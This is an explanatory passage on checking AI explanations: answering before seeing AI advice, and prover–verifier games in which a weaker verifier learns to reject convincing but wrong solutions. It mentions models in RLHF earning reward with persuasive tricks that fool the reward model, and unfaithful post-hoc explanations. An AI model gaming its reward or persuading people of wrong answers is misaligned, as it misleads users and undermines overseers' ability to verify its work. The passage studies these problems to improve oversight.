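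Answering first doesn't reliably protect people from a persuasive argument either. Everyone in Rahman and colleagues' experiment answered before the exchange, but half of those who were right gave up their answer when a single adviser argued against it. People in Spillner and colleagues' Eurovision experiment also answered first, but they hardly ever switched. A first answer may protect people mainly when they have little reason to think the AI knows better.

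The time needed to answer before seeing the AI's explanation depends on the problem. Someone who had to decide whether 8,633 is prime before seeing "89 × 97" would do all the work the explanation could have saved. Answering first makes more sense when the explanation is hard to check and the person knows enough to form an independent view, as was the case for the trivia players who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

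### Training for checkability

Developers could also train models to write explanations that are easy to check. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model judges whether they are right. Researchers reward the prover for right answers that the verifier accepts. They also train a prover to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and train the verifier to recognize them. In ordinary RLHF, a model keeps earning rewards for a persuasive trick that fools the reward model, whereas in this game the verifier can learn to reject the trick.

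Zhu and colleagues cite Kirchner and others (2024) as evidence that this training produces reasoning that people can follow too. This evidence matters because the verifier is a language model, and text that is easy for a model to check could still be hard for a person.

Training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate. If the model finds the right answer by a method the verifier can't follow, it gets less reward than for an answer with a simpler solution, so over time it may stop using methods that work on hard problems. Kim and Lee (2026) call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and propose a decoupled version of the game to reduce it. In principle, developers can have one model find the answer and another write it up for checking. The written version would be a post-hoc explanation and might be unfaithful, but a reader could still verify it.

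If the game's rewards depend only on the final answer, it has the same gap as automatic checks of the result, because unsound explanations of right answers still earn a reward. To discourage them, someone would also have to label the individual steps, which brings back the work of checking.
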